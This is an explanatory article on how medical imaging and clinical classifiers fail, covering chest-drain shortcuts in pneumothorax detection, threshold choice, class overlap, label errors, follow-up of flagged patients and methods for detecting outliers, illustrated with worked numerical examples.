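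*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated. The network performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

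The gap alone does not prove a shortcut, because pneumothoraces without a drain could be smaller and harder to see. But *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* grouped cases by pneumothorax size and found that a network of the same kind did poorly on cases without drains in every size group. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that their networks gave higher scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, and size can't explain the higher scores in patients without one.

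Kina and Petersen (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They built training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. The network had an AUROC of 0.995 when every test case fitted this pattern, but only 0.23, far worse than guessing, when every test case broke it. In the latter case, the network usually gave a higher score to a person with a drain and no pneumothorax than to a person with a pneumothorax and no drain. The test set had only 100 images, but the result was stable over ten training runs.

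Without changing the network, Kina and Petersen then rescaled its scores separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. This brought the AUROC to 0.73 on both kinds of test case. The network had therefore learned real signs of the disease, but the drain had outweighed them in its scores.

For example, suppose half the training images show a pneumothorax. With the 75% pattern, the odds of pneumothorax are then 3 to 1 for an image with a drain and 1 to 3 for an image without. Suppose also that a patient has no drain, but the lung has an appearance twice as common in people with a pneumothorax as in people without. Multiplying 1 to 3 by 2 gives odds of 2 to 3, a probability of 0.40, so the model classifies the patient as healthy. If the model did not use drains as evidence, the odds would be 2 to 1 and the probability 0.67.

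This error is a shortcut, but one could also say that the model underweights the lung, or that a threshold of 0.5 is too high for people without drains. One patient can show more than one kind of failure. "Shortcut" is the most useful description here because we can use it to predict which other patients the model will miss.

If the drain were a yes-or-no entry in a table, an attribution would expose the problem immediately. Starting from even odds, "no drain" would contribute −1.10 to the log-odds and the lung +0.69. In an X-ray the shortcut is harder to find, because a missing drain has no location for a heatmap to highlight. The heatmap of a correctly classified patient with a drain may well highlight the tube, so when a network misses a patient, inspecting the heatmaps of correctly classified patients can help. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*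 (2020) describes earlier work that used explanations and artificially generated images to show that many high-scoring COVID-19 classifiers relied on unwanted features.

Later work on drains suggests that developers can avoid the problem, but that it persists. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded all images with drains and marked the location of each pneumothorax. Both systems reached an AUROC above 0.94, although on different images from the earlier studies. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn from images and text together, and six of them did better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

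Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap for one such model, with an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence of improvement because they also split the images without pneumothorax by drain, and a drain can't help the model rank images that all show one. The drain labels for those images are also unreliable. They came from another network, which had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers checked by eye. It labelled 46% of the X-rays without pneumothorax as showing a drain, compared with 15% for women and 23% for men in a hand-labelled sample used by Olesen and colleagues.

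### Misplaced thresholds

The model assigned the gait patient in the worked example a 0.21 probability of being a patient, which was below the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the clinic considers a missed patient nine times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability that someone is a patient, the clinic should then classify them as one when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.10. With that threshold, the model would have classified this person correctly.

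The attribution is the same with either threshold, and its values are all reasonable, so examining it will not reveal a fault. The margin is more informative because a case just below the threshold is the kind that a better threshold would correct. A counterfactual explanation would also change with the threshold.

Krause and colleagues chose the threshold that produced the fewest errors, 0.531, and so counted a missed admission and a false alarm as equally bad. This is defensible when an error results in an unprepared or unused bed, but it would be a poor rule for a dangerous disease. A threshold that works at one hospital can also fail at another.

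### Overlap between classes

Suppose now that hip range is the only measurement. Half the people are patients, and hip range follows a bell curve in each group, with a mean of −0.6 for patients and +0.6 for healthy people and a standard deviation of 0.8 in both. The best possible threshold is zero, and it misclassifies 23% of patients. At a hip range of 0.8, the gait patient's value, the probability of being a patient is 18%. The best possible model calls everyone with that value healthy and is wrong about 18% of them.

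In the admission data, for example, twenty-five patients had received only the same two drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease. The classifier predicted that doctors would send all of them home, but doctors admitted seven. No classifier that uses only medications can separate those seven from the other eighteen, because their inputs are identical. Their attributions must also be identical, apart from random variation between runs, so the wrong predictions have the same explanation as the correct ones.

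Such an error can arguably be called a "failure" because the patient suffers the same consequences as from any other wrong prediction. The "best possible model" is also the best only for the measurements somebody chose. If the hospital had recorded how well those 25 people were breathing, the two groups might have separated, and the error would have been attributed to a missing input.

A misclassification seems harder to call a model failure when no available measurement would have corrected it. If a model gives 100 people an 18% probability of disease and classifies them all as healthy, and 82 of them are, it has made no mistake that a developer could repair. Reporting "healthy" to a clinician without the 18% would be a mistake. It is more accurate to call the 18 misclassifications a limit of the measurements and to reserve "failure" for cases where a known and obtainable change would have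 helped.

It is hard to know which situation applies because nobody can observe the best possible model. Exact duplicates like those 25 patients are common only in simple data. In the hip study, each case has 2,100 values and no two cases are alike, so a claim that the classes overlap is usually a guess.

Correra, Gunnarsson and colleagues (2025) make such a guess in *An Explainable Radiomics-Based Classification Model for Sarcoma Diagnosis*. Sarcomas are rare cancers of bone and soft tissue. The researchers outlined tumours in 186 MRI scans from 86 patients, outlined 175 regions of healthy tissue in scans from the same patients, and computed 851 features of brightness, texture and shape for each region. A false negative in this study is therefore a tumour region classified as healthy tissue, not a patient classified as healthy. The classifier, a random forest, correctly classified 72.4%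 of the 58 test samples and misclassified seven of the 30 tumours among them.

"Explaining individual misclassified patients in medical classifiers" uses LIME to explain one false negative and one false positive. The model used 849 features, and individual contributions were mostly between 0.01 and 0.03 in either direction. In the false negative, most of the ten features shown favoured "healthy", while three weakly favoured "sarcoma". In a correctly classified healthy sample, all ten favoured "healthy". The charts for the missed tumour and the healthy sample therefore differed in the direction of only three small contributions, and each chart omits more than 800 features. The model's ten most important features account for only about 13% of total importance.

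The names of the features do not help much either. The most important feature is the mean brightness of the region after a filter has picked out fine detail in one direction. Radiologists do not know what value to expect in a sarcoma, so they cannot say that the model weighed this feature wrongly.

Correra and colleagues suggest that the false negative may reflect overlapping feature distributions. The best of eight other algorithms reached an accuracy of only 74.1% on the same data, which supports this. But 86 patients are very few for learning how to weigh 849 features, so all the algorithms may have had too little data. The explanation of the error is equally compatible with overlapping distributions and too little data.

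### Grouping errors

A single case, such as the cardiac-arrest patient or the missed sarcoma, rarely proves a systematic fault, because one error doesn't show how often the model is wrong on similar cases. The error may be bad luck if the model misclassifies 5% of them, but something needs repair if it misclassifies half. Estimating this error rate requires deciding which cases count as similar.

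A radiologist spotted the chest drain pattern by eye. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find it by clustering pneumothorax cases according to the network's internal representation of each image. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% in the cluster with few. The same method failed to separate the groups they already knew about in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

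Olesen and colleagues used a refined version to find a possible new shortcut, ECG cables, in classifiers for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Among people without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. They also tested the drain finding. Their pneumothorax classifier performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once they made the share of drains the same for both sexes. Such tests matter because clusters usually differ in several ways at once, including which other diseases the patients have.

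Krause and colleagues grouped cases by their explanations. For each patient, their program removed medications one at a time, always taking the one with the largest effect on the score, until the predicted class changed. The removed medications were the explanation. The program then put all patients with the same explanation into one row and counted the correct and incorrect predictions. Small groups can have a high error rate by chance, so the researchers set aside explanations shared by 20 patients or fewer.

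The rows add context that the explanation of an individual error lacks. In the ibuprofen group, doctors admitted only 13 of 231 patients. The model's prediction that these patients would go home was a good rule with a few exceptions, so a missed admission in this group is worth reviewing individually. The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the salt solution in a drip, with 313 patients. Doctors admitted 99 of them, and the model missed 93 of those admissions. Salt solution is mostly given alongside other treatments and indicates little about how ill a patient is, so these errors come from the limits of the data, and reviewing individual patients would not fix them.

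Grouping also revealed a problem that no single explanation could have shown. When the researchers obtained a larger dataset, with 123,664 patients in its test set, the AUROC of the medication model fell from 0.80 to 0.68. About half of the test set, 62,776 patients, had exactly the same score, and none of them had any medication on record. An empty explanation is unremarkable for any one of these patients, since many people leave an emergency department without receiving a drug. But Krause and colleagues took the large number of them as a hint of a "capturing error", meaning that the hospital's system had failed to record drugs that patients did receive.

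The admission rates support them. Doctors admitted 11,394 of these patients, or 18%, compared with 20% of the whole test set. People who truly needed no medication would presumably be admitted much less often. When the researchers removed patients without medication from the data, the AUROC returned to 0.80.

Krause and colleagues also added each patient's final diagnosis, which raised the AUROC to 0.88. The largest group was then 2,619 patients whose diagnosis was "Unspecified", and doctors had admitted about 80% of them. The researchers traced this to an old hospital policy that let doctors leave out the diagnosis when they admitted a patient, so the model had learned to predict admission from a missing diagnosis. More generally, doctors settle on a diagnosis at about the time they decide on admission, so the new model was largely reproducing a decision they had already made. Krause and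 colleagues concluded that the less accurate model, based on medications alone, was more useful.

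## The patient's actual condition and doubtful labels

The reference label is often the only record of a patient's actual condition, and it can mislead. In each of the four situations below, a classifier's prediction can differ from the label and still be correct about the patient, though the meaning of "correct" varies between them.

| Situation | Typical disagreement | The classifier is right if |
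| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery or successful treatment | Label "patient", prediction "healthy" | the patient functions normally at the time of measurement |
| Mild disease | Either direction, close to a cut-off | its answer fits the question (any disease, or disease above a certain severity) |
| Disease not yet detectable | Label "healthy", prediction "patient" | the disease was already present, which usually only later tests can show |
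| Wrong label | Either direction | the label did not meet its own definition when somebody recorded it |

A classifier that predicts "healthy" for a recovered hip patient is right about how she walks but wrong about her surgical history. When a classifier disagrees with a patient's label, it is right regardless of the question only if the label is wrong, provided that people agree on the definition of the disease.

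### Recovery after joint replacement

If a classifier can separate impaired from healthy walking, its score should move towards "healthy" as a patient recovers. The hopeful interpretation of the misclassified hip patient depends on this, and a few research groups have tested it on people with artificial knees. The field is small, and the systematic review *Identifying Gait-Related Functional Outcomes in Post-Knee Surgery Patients Using Machine Learning* found only six suitable studies among 405 articles.

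In *Can the Output of a Learned Classification Model*, Emmerzaal, De Brabandere and colleagues (2022) used motion sensors to study 19 people with knee arthritis and 20 people without symptoms. They trained a model on how both groups walked before the patients' operations, and it separated the two groups well. Six weeks after surgery, the model classified every patient as healthy, yet a substantial number of them could not manage the three-step test staircase.

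The model had most likely learned how people walk on a worn-out knee. Surgery removed that pattern, but the patients then walked abnormally in a different way that was not in the training data. When the researchers trained a second model on walking at six weeks, its scores improved gradually over the following months, and it placed 38% of patients on the healthy side at 12 months. The same check would be worthwhile for the hip patients whom Stetter and colleagues' classifiers placed with the healthy group after surgery.

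The second model's scores matched the patients' own accounts only loosely. Between six weeks and 12 months, changes in score correlated at −0.37 with changes on a questionnaire about daily activities, which could be chance in so small a group (p = 0.15). Emmerzaal and colleagues cite earlier work with another program, the Cardiff Classifier, in which, six months after surgery, 23% of knee patients came out as healthy on their gait and 74% on their questionnaires.

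The results for the Cardiff Classifier were even less hopeful in *Which osteoarthritic gait features recover following total knee replacement surgery?* (Biggs, Whatling and colleagues, 2019). The classifier correctly classified all 30 patients before surgery and all 30 healthy volunteers. At a median of 13 months after surgery, it classified only three patients as healthy. Patients reported much less pain, with their average score rising from 27.5 to 82.1 on a scale where 100 is best, but none of the knee measurements in the classifier improved significantly.

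As in the 2020 hip study, the patients were much older (about 71 on average, against 40) and heavier than the healthy group. With a matched control group, more of them might have fallen on the healthy side. But other studies also find lasting differences. Metcalfe, Stewart and colleagues (2017) report in *Abnormal loading and functional deficits are present in both limbs* that joint loading often remains abnormal after knee replacement. In *Identification of Patients with Similar Gait Compensating Strategies*, 51 hip patients still walked differently from 46 healthy people a year after surgery.

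A fully normal gait is therefore possible after joint replacement but uncommon even after a year. If a classifier labels many patients healthy within weeks of surgery, we should first suspect that the classifier is wrong.

### Mild disease near a cut-off

Many diseases come in degrees, and the label depends on the chosen cut-off. One example is the heart's ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. In 2019, Attia and colleagues published a network that estimates from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether a person's ejection fraction is very low. The reference test is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, with a cut-off of 35%. If the network flags someone with an ejection fraction of 36%, this counts as a false positive, just as it would for someone with a healthy heart.

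According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a review, 59% of the network's false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, which means mild to moderate dysfunction. In the same review, 35% of the people flagged were below the 35% cut-off and 63.4% were below 50%. Those figures would put the share of false positives in the 35% to 49% range at 44%, unless the network's own threshold also changed. On either figure, about half of the false positives were people whose hearts did pump poorly, though not poorly enough to fall below the cut-off.

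The definition of a false positive affects most of the people such a tool flags. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (2026) tested a similar device on 13,960 people at four American sites, and only 30.5% of those the device flagged had a low ejection fraction.

Mild disease can also produce false negatives, because the measurements of a mildly ill patient lie closer to those of healthy people. Before surgery, one of the 30 knee patients in the study by Biggs and colleagues was close to the classifier's boundary. This patient had the group's second-best questionnaire score, 34 out of 48 against an average of 19.5. With a slightly different boundary, the classifier would have classified this patient as healthy, which would have been reasonable given the knee's fairly good condition.

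But the patient was waiting for a knee replacement, so "healthy" would have been the wrong diagnosis. This distinction matters even more for heart disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure*, another review, stresses that people with early dysfunction may have no symptoms for a long time and that treatment in this period can prevent further decline. Screening programs are meant to find these people, so missing them is an error even when their disease is mild.

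### Heart disease before the scan shows it

Other people flagged by the ECG network had a normal echocardiogram. If the network had detected something real, they should later develop heart dysfunction more often than people it did not flag, and several studies have found this. The same review reports that the false positives in the 2019 study had four times the risk of later dysfunction. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025) gives a five-fold risk over five years for the same study. It calls people who appear healthy but have a high predisposition to disease "previvors".

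More recent results come from patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (2025) estimated that 38% of false positives and 8.5% of true negatives went on to develop dysfunction. The median follow-up was only 117 days. *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026) followed such patients for an average of 4.1 years. After adjustment for other factors, new drops in ejection fraction to 40% or below occurred at about twelve times the rate in patients the model rated high-risk as in those it rated low-risk (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 19.1). New dysfunction was also significantly more common in high-risk patients whose ejection fraction had been above 40% at the start.

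This is good evidence that the ECG contains information about the future that the first echocardiogram lacks, but weaker evidence that the flagged people were already ill. An ECG can reflect things that raise the risk of heart failure, such as age or long-standing high blood pressure, years before the heart weakens. Doctors may also have ordered more repeat scans for patients who worried them, and more scans find more disease. On the 2025 figures, most of the false positives had not developed dysfunction by the end of follow-up, so "healthy" may have been the right label for them.

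Evidence about all flagged people can also be mistaken for evidence about the false positives. In *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* (2025), 34.2% of 339 flagged patients had a major cardiac event or died within two years, compared with 11.9% of those not flagged. But 84 of the 339 were true positives. If all 84 had an event, which is an extreme assumption, only about 32 of the 255 false positives did, or 12.5%. That is nearly the same rate as in the unflagged patients, so the published totals can't show that the false positives were at higher risk.

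### Suspected Parkinson's disease with a normal scan

A doctor can diagnose Parkinson's disease in a patient whose brain scan is normal. Neurologists diagnose the disease from symptoms such as slowness, stiffness and tremor. A scan can then measure dopamine transporters, which become scarce as the disease destroys the nerve endings that carry them. *Diagnoses behind patients with hard-to-classify tremor and normal DaT-SPECT* reports that 4 to 15% of clinically diagnosed patients in drug trials had normal scans. Researchers call these cases SWEDD, for "scans without evidence of dopaminergic deficit". A classifier that used only the scan would label these patients healthy, and each would count as a false negative if the reference label were the clinical diagnosis.

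Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Patients with scans without evidence of dopaminergic deficit (SWEDD)*, followed up 50 such patients after two years. Doctors confirmed Parkinson's disease in 13 and ruled it out in 37, so the original diagnosis was wrong in about three quarters of cases and the scan was more often correct.

However, only 11 of the 37 had no neurological disorder at all. Nine had essential tremor, five had a psychogenic illness, and the other twelve had conditions ranging from Alzheimer's disease to spinocerebellar ataxia. A prediction of "no Parkinson's disease" would have been correct for 37 of the 50 patients, but a prediction of "healthy" for only 11. Many medical classifiers have only two classes and call the second one "healthy" or "normal", although that class can only indicate the absence of one disease.

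It is less clear what was wrong with the 13 confirmed patients. They may have had Parkinson's disease at a stage too early for the scan to detect. Their average transporter level in the putamen, the part of the brain where the loss usually starts, fell from 2.0 to 1.7 over the two years, still far above the 0.8 that typical patients had at the start. Lee and colleagues compared the 13 with typical patients who had equally severe symptoms, found that the 13 had much better scans, and concluded that SWEDD is probably a different disease. But the final diagnosis was again clinical, so a few of these 13 labels may be wrong too.

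Another test, for a protein called alpha-synuclein that accumulates in Parkinson's disease, gives some support to the idea of early disease. *Parkinson's Disease*, a review of alpha-synuclein screening, describes a study that tested the spinal fluid of 20 SWEDD patients for the protein. Four tested positive, and two of those four had abnormal scans four years after joining the study. A scan-based classifier would have correctly read those two patients' initial scans as normal but missed their disease.

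Such cases seem to be the exception. In *Distinctive clinical and imaging trajectories in SWEDD and Parkinson's disease patients*, symptoms and scans worsened over two years only in the patients with typical Parkinson's disease. Kim (2026), in *Equivocal Dopamine Transporter Imaging*, reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and also found that most SWEDD patients don't progress the way Parkinson's disease normally does. Some scans that seemed to turn abnormal may have been borderline from the start, or the second image may just have been sharper. Kim advises against repeating the scan for everyone, but considers a second scan reasonable if symptoms clearly progress, perhaps after about 12 months. Improvement on levodopa, the standard drug, doesn't confirm Parkinson's disease because other conditions respond to it too.

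### Labels that were wrong from the start

Sometimes the patient's condition is clear from the record and the label is still wrong. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained a classifier to predict whether a pathology report contains a finding that Kentucky's cancer registry has to record. In a test on about 418,000 reports, the classifier produced 478 false negatives. The researchers read 30 of these and found nothing reportable in 26, many of which stated outright that there was no sign of cancer. The other four were real misses, all of rare conditions, including an unusual head and neck cancer.

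The researchers also read 30 false positives and found that nine contained a clearly reportable finding. In a separate audit, two specialists independently re-read 600 reports, half of them labelled reportable, and a third specialist settled their disagreements. They changed 62 of the 300 "reportable" labels and only one of the other 300.

The errors went almost entirely in one direction because of how the reports were labelled. A single specialist had sorted them quickly and kept anything that might be cancer. Most of the 62 reports had the category "needs review", which the dataset counted as "reportable". This is sensible for a registry, where missing a cancer is worse than reviewing a report unnecessarily. But the label then indicates whether someone should look at the report, while the classifier's users want to know whether it describes a cancer.

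Labels can also differ because doctors use different definitions. Zhao, Murphy and colleagues (2021) built a network that detects 24 heart abnormalities from ECGs and came second of 41 teams in an international competition. To find out why it made errors, they examined left axis deviation, in which the heart's electrical signal points too far to the left. They expected its labels to be reliable because well-known rules define it. Two clinicians independently re-read 50 false positives and 50 false negatives.

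The two clinicians agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement with the labels was slightly worse than chance, at −0.06 and −0.16. Each clinician agreed with the model that the abnormality was absent in 38 of the 50 false negatives. They agreed with the model less often on the 50 false positives, where one saw the abnormality in 9 and the other in 15.

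Because the sample contains only cases in which model and label disagree, a clinician who rejects the label automatically agrees with the model. Excluding the ECGs they were unsure about, the clinicians sided with the model in 54% and 58% of cases. They therefore split their support almost evenly between model and label, even though the kappa values could be read as showing that the labels are very poor.

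Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the labels judged wrong may be correct under a different definition of the diagnosis. British textbooks require the main deflection to point downwards in one particular lead, but some Chinese textbooks do not. The training data came from several hospitals. If one of them used the looser definition, its labels were correct by its own standard, but two clinicians trained under the stricter one would both reject them. Deciding whether the model or the label was right about such an ECG therefore requires choosing a definition first.

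Even when a model is very accurate, some of its few apparent errors can be due to wrong labels. Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, trained a classifier to find reports of medical-device incidents that involved information technology. It made four errors in 741 test reports, all false positives. The researchers read the four reports and found that experts had mislabelled two of them. One described a mix-up of images after a communication error, and the other described a system that froze. The remaining two were real errors, in which the model had relied on words such as "handpiece" and "numbers". Four cases are too few to show how common label errors are, but the example shows that checking for them can take only a few minutes of reading.

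### How many disagreements are label errors

Suppose a model is right about the actual condition of 90% of 1,000 patients, and the labels are right about 95%. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to go wrong on a patient with a wrong label than on any other. With two classes, the expected numbers are:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
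| **Model right** | 855 (agree) | 45 (disagree) |
| **Model wrong** | 95 (disagree) | 5 (agree) |

The model and the labels disagree on 95 + 45 = 140 patients. The label is wrong for 45 of them, or 32%. Measured against the labels, the model's accuracy is 86%, while its true accuracy is 90%. The five patients for whom both the model and the label are wrong count as correct predictions.

The share of disagreements in which the label is wrong rises as models improve. With the same labels, a 99% accurate model would produce only about 59 disagreements, and the label would be wrong in 84% of them, compared with 17% for an 80% accurate model.

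The share of false negatives that are label errors also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are ill, and the model and the labels have the same accuracies as before in both groups. The labels then wrongly mark 45 of the 900 healthy people as patients, and the model correctly classifies about 40 of them as healthy. Of the 95 ill people with a correct label, the model misses about 10. So there are about 50 false negatives, and four in five of them are label errors. Among the 90 or so false positives, only about one in twenty is a label error. This result assumes that healthy people are wrongly labeled as patients at the same rate as ill people are wrongly labeled as healthy. In the hip study, where "patient" meant a recent operation, a healthy person could hardly have been labeled a patient by mistake.

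The independence assumption is the most likely to fail, because a model trained on faulty labels can learn their errors. In the Kentucky audit, the classifier agreed with 61 of the 62 wrong "reportable" labels. If the model in the example repeated 49 of its 50 label errors, about the same proportion, and still had a true accuracy of 90%, it would disagree with only 52 labels. Just one of those labels would be wrong, and the measured accuracy would be 94.8%, higher than the true accuracy.

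This is consistent with the finding that 26 of 30 sampled false negatives in Kentucky were label errors, because the classifier missed very few real cancers. If 62 of every 300 "reportable" labels are wrong, the test data contained about 32,000 wrong "reportable" labels. If 26 of every 30 false negatives are label errors, about 414 of the 478 false negatives were mislabelled. Reviewing all the false negatives would therefore uncover little more than 1% of the wrong labels, even though most of the reviewed reports would be mislabelled.

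### When "the patient is really well" becomes an excuse

One can explain any false negative by saying that the patient was actually healthy. If the only evidence is the classifier's own output, the claim is circular, and one could defend a model that missed every patient in the same way.

One can test the claim by following the missed patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* did this for a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. Over a median of four years, these shares of each group died of heart disease or went to hospital with heart failure:

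| Group | Share with an event |
| --- | --- |
| Ill, and flagged by the model (true positives) | 5.3% |
| Ill, but missed (false negatives) | 2.5% |
| Not ill, but flagged (false positives) | 0.5% |
| Not ill, and not flagged (true negatives) | 0.2% |

The missed patients had events about half as often as those the model detected, so their disease was probably milder on average. But they had events about twelve times as often as the true negatives. These are raw percentages, so differences in age could explain part of the gap, but it would still be hard to argue that the missed patients were healthy.

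The Kentucky results also show that label noise doesn't explain every false negative. Four of the 30 sampled false negatives were real misses, which suggests about 64 among all 478, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 140. All four involved rare conditions, so anyone who dismissed the false negatives as label noise would overlook the patients for whom the classifier works worst.

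The independent evidence needed depends on the claim. To show that the misclassified hip patient walked well, someone would need to have assessed the patient around the day of the recording without knowing the classifier's output, for example with a timed walk, a stair climb or a physiotherapist's examination. A second classifier that used the same sensor data would add little. A questionnaire would be of limited help, because many knee patients reported good function while their gait remained abnormal. The other patients would have to take the same tests, because the explanation would fail if the patient classified as healthy did no better than the rest.

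Checking a doubtful label requires someone who knows neither the label nor the prediction to reread the original record against a written definition. The rereading should include cases where the model and the label agree, since most of the errors may be among them. Checking for a disease that may be too early to detect requires follow-up, with the same tests at the same intervals for people the model flagged and people it did not.

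## Outliers

An outlier is a case whose measurements are far from the training data or very rare in them. Whether a case counts as an outlier depends on the dataset. In the 2020 hip study, a 25-year-old would have been unusual among the patients but typical of the healthy group. It also depends on which measurements are used, because someone with an unusual gait can have an ordinary blood panel.

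A case can lie far from the training data for several reasons, and the right response differs between them.

| Kind of outlier | Example from a gait laboratory | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement fault | A sensor slips and records a hip angle that no joint could reach | Repeat the measurement |
| Population the model never saw | A child walks in a laboratory that trained its model on adults | Disregard the prediction |
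| Rare but genuine form of the disease | A patient has an uncommon hip deformity and an equally uncommon limp | Keep the case and look for more like it |
| Unusual combination of ordinary values | One hip moves more than average and the other less | Check the recording, then examine the patient |

It is often impossible to tell from the data alone whether an outlier is a rare but real case or a measurement error. Patient P4's gait was asymmetric in the opposite direction to the other patients', and the classifier got the operated side wrong in all 50 gait cycles. This could be a rare way of walking after surgery, but swapping the left and right sensors would also have reversed the asymmetry in every cycle. The repetition rules out a momentary fault, but not one that lasted for the whole recording.

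### Measuring distance from the training data

The simplest check for outliers is the z-score, the number of standard deviations a measurement lies from the mean. A common rule treats any measurement with a z-score beyond 3 in either direction as an outlier. Because this rule checks each measurement separately, it can flag an impossible hip angle but misses unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary.

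Nearest-neighbour methods use all the measurements together. They find the k training cases most similar to the new case, with k often between 5 and 50, and average the distances to them. A large average means that the training data contain nothing similar. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but irrelevant measurements count as much as relevant ones. In gait data, each person contributes many similar cycles. If the search includes the patient's own other cycles, even a patient with a very unusual gait will have close neighbours, so the neighbours should come from other people.

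Mahalanobis distance takes into account how measurements vary together. For a case x, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ from the training data, it is

d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

With two standardised measurements a and b, whose correlation is ρ, this becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a and b are the ranges of the left and right hip, with a correlation of 0.9 because people who swing one leg widely usually swing the other widely too. One person has the values (2, 2) and another has (2, −2).

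| Person | z-scores | Straight-line distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hips move a lot | 2 and 2 | 2.8 | √(0.8 / 0.19) ≈ 2.1 |
| One moves a lot, the other little | 2 and −2 | 2.8 | √(15.2 / 0.19) ≈ 8.9 |

Taken separately, the values are equally ordinary in both people. But with a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the two hips has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The second person's difference is 4, or 8.9 standard deviations. If the data follow a bell curve, about 12% of people lie further out than the first person and almost nobody lies further out than the second.

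A distance of 8.9 isn't always large, however, because Mahalanobis distance grows with the number of measurements. With the 74 simple statistics of the hip study, a typical case would lie about √74, or 8.6, from the mean. The threshold for outliers therefore has to come from the distances of ordinary cases. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. The hip study had 940 cycles with 2,100 waveform values each, so the estimated matrix would have no inverse without further assumptions.

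Measuring distance to a single mean can also be misleading. The 47 people in the hip study had an average age of about 39, but one group was in their twenties and the other was mostly in late middle age. A 39-year-old would have a distance of about zero on age even if nobody in the study was close to 39. Researchers therefore usually measure the distance to the mean of each class, or to several centres within a class.

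Outlier detection methods for images usually measure distance between a network's internal features instead of between pixels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. In larger networks, keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the relevant features differed between kinds of outlier, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind will turn up. A short distance in a medical network's features is therefore weak evidence that a patient resembles the training patients.

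### The sample-hardness taxonomy

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) divides cases that are hard for a model to learn into three types. Below, P(x) is the probability of a set of measurements, and P(y | x) is the probability of a label given those measurements.

| Type | How hard cases differ from easy ones | Medical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabelled | P(y \| x) differs, P(x) is the same | A patient with a disease whose record says otherwise |
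| Out-of-distribution | P(x) differs, and the original source of data could not have produced the case | Children in a dataset of adults |
| Atypical | P(x) differs, and the original source produces such cases, but rarely | A young man with prostate cancer |

Seedat and colleagues recommend treating out-of-distribution and atypical cases differently. Out-of-distribution cases are likely to be errors or anomalies, which a developer may want to remove. Atypical cases are valid, and a developer may need to collect more like them. Measurement faults and patients from unseen populations are out-of-distribution, while rare forms of a disease are atypical. An unusual combination of ordinary values could be either, depending on whether it can occur in a real patient.

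The boundary between the two types is clear in theory but hard to apply, because nobody can observe everything that a data source could produce. If a hospital has no record of a certain gait, that gait may be impossible there or may occur once in 10,000 patients. Even Seedat and colleagues count a patient with very high but plausible cholesterol as "near" out-of-distribution, although a plausible value at the end of the range seems to fit their definition of atypical better.

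One study tested how well 13 existing methods find hard cases. It used two clean image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered a known share of the images. It gave some a wrong label, added noise to some, replaced some with unrelated pictures, and shifted or magnified others to make them atypical. Each method gave every image a hardness score, and the study checked whether the altered images scored highest. The experiment covered eight kinds of alteration and more than 14,000 setups.

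Labels changed at random and unrelated pictures were much easier to detect than atypical images or labels changed to a plausible alternative. The best detectors overall tracked the model's confidence during training. One of them, AUM, takes the model's score for the recorded class, subtracts the highest score for any other class, and averages the result over all rounds of training:

AUM = (1/T) Σₜ [ score of the recorded class − highest other score ]

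A low or negative average marks a hard case. A detector based on distance to the class centre was better suited to detecting changes in the data than wrong labels. All the detectors became much less accurate as the share of hard cases grew. Seedat and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment on chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked.

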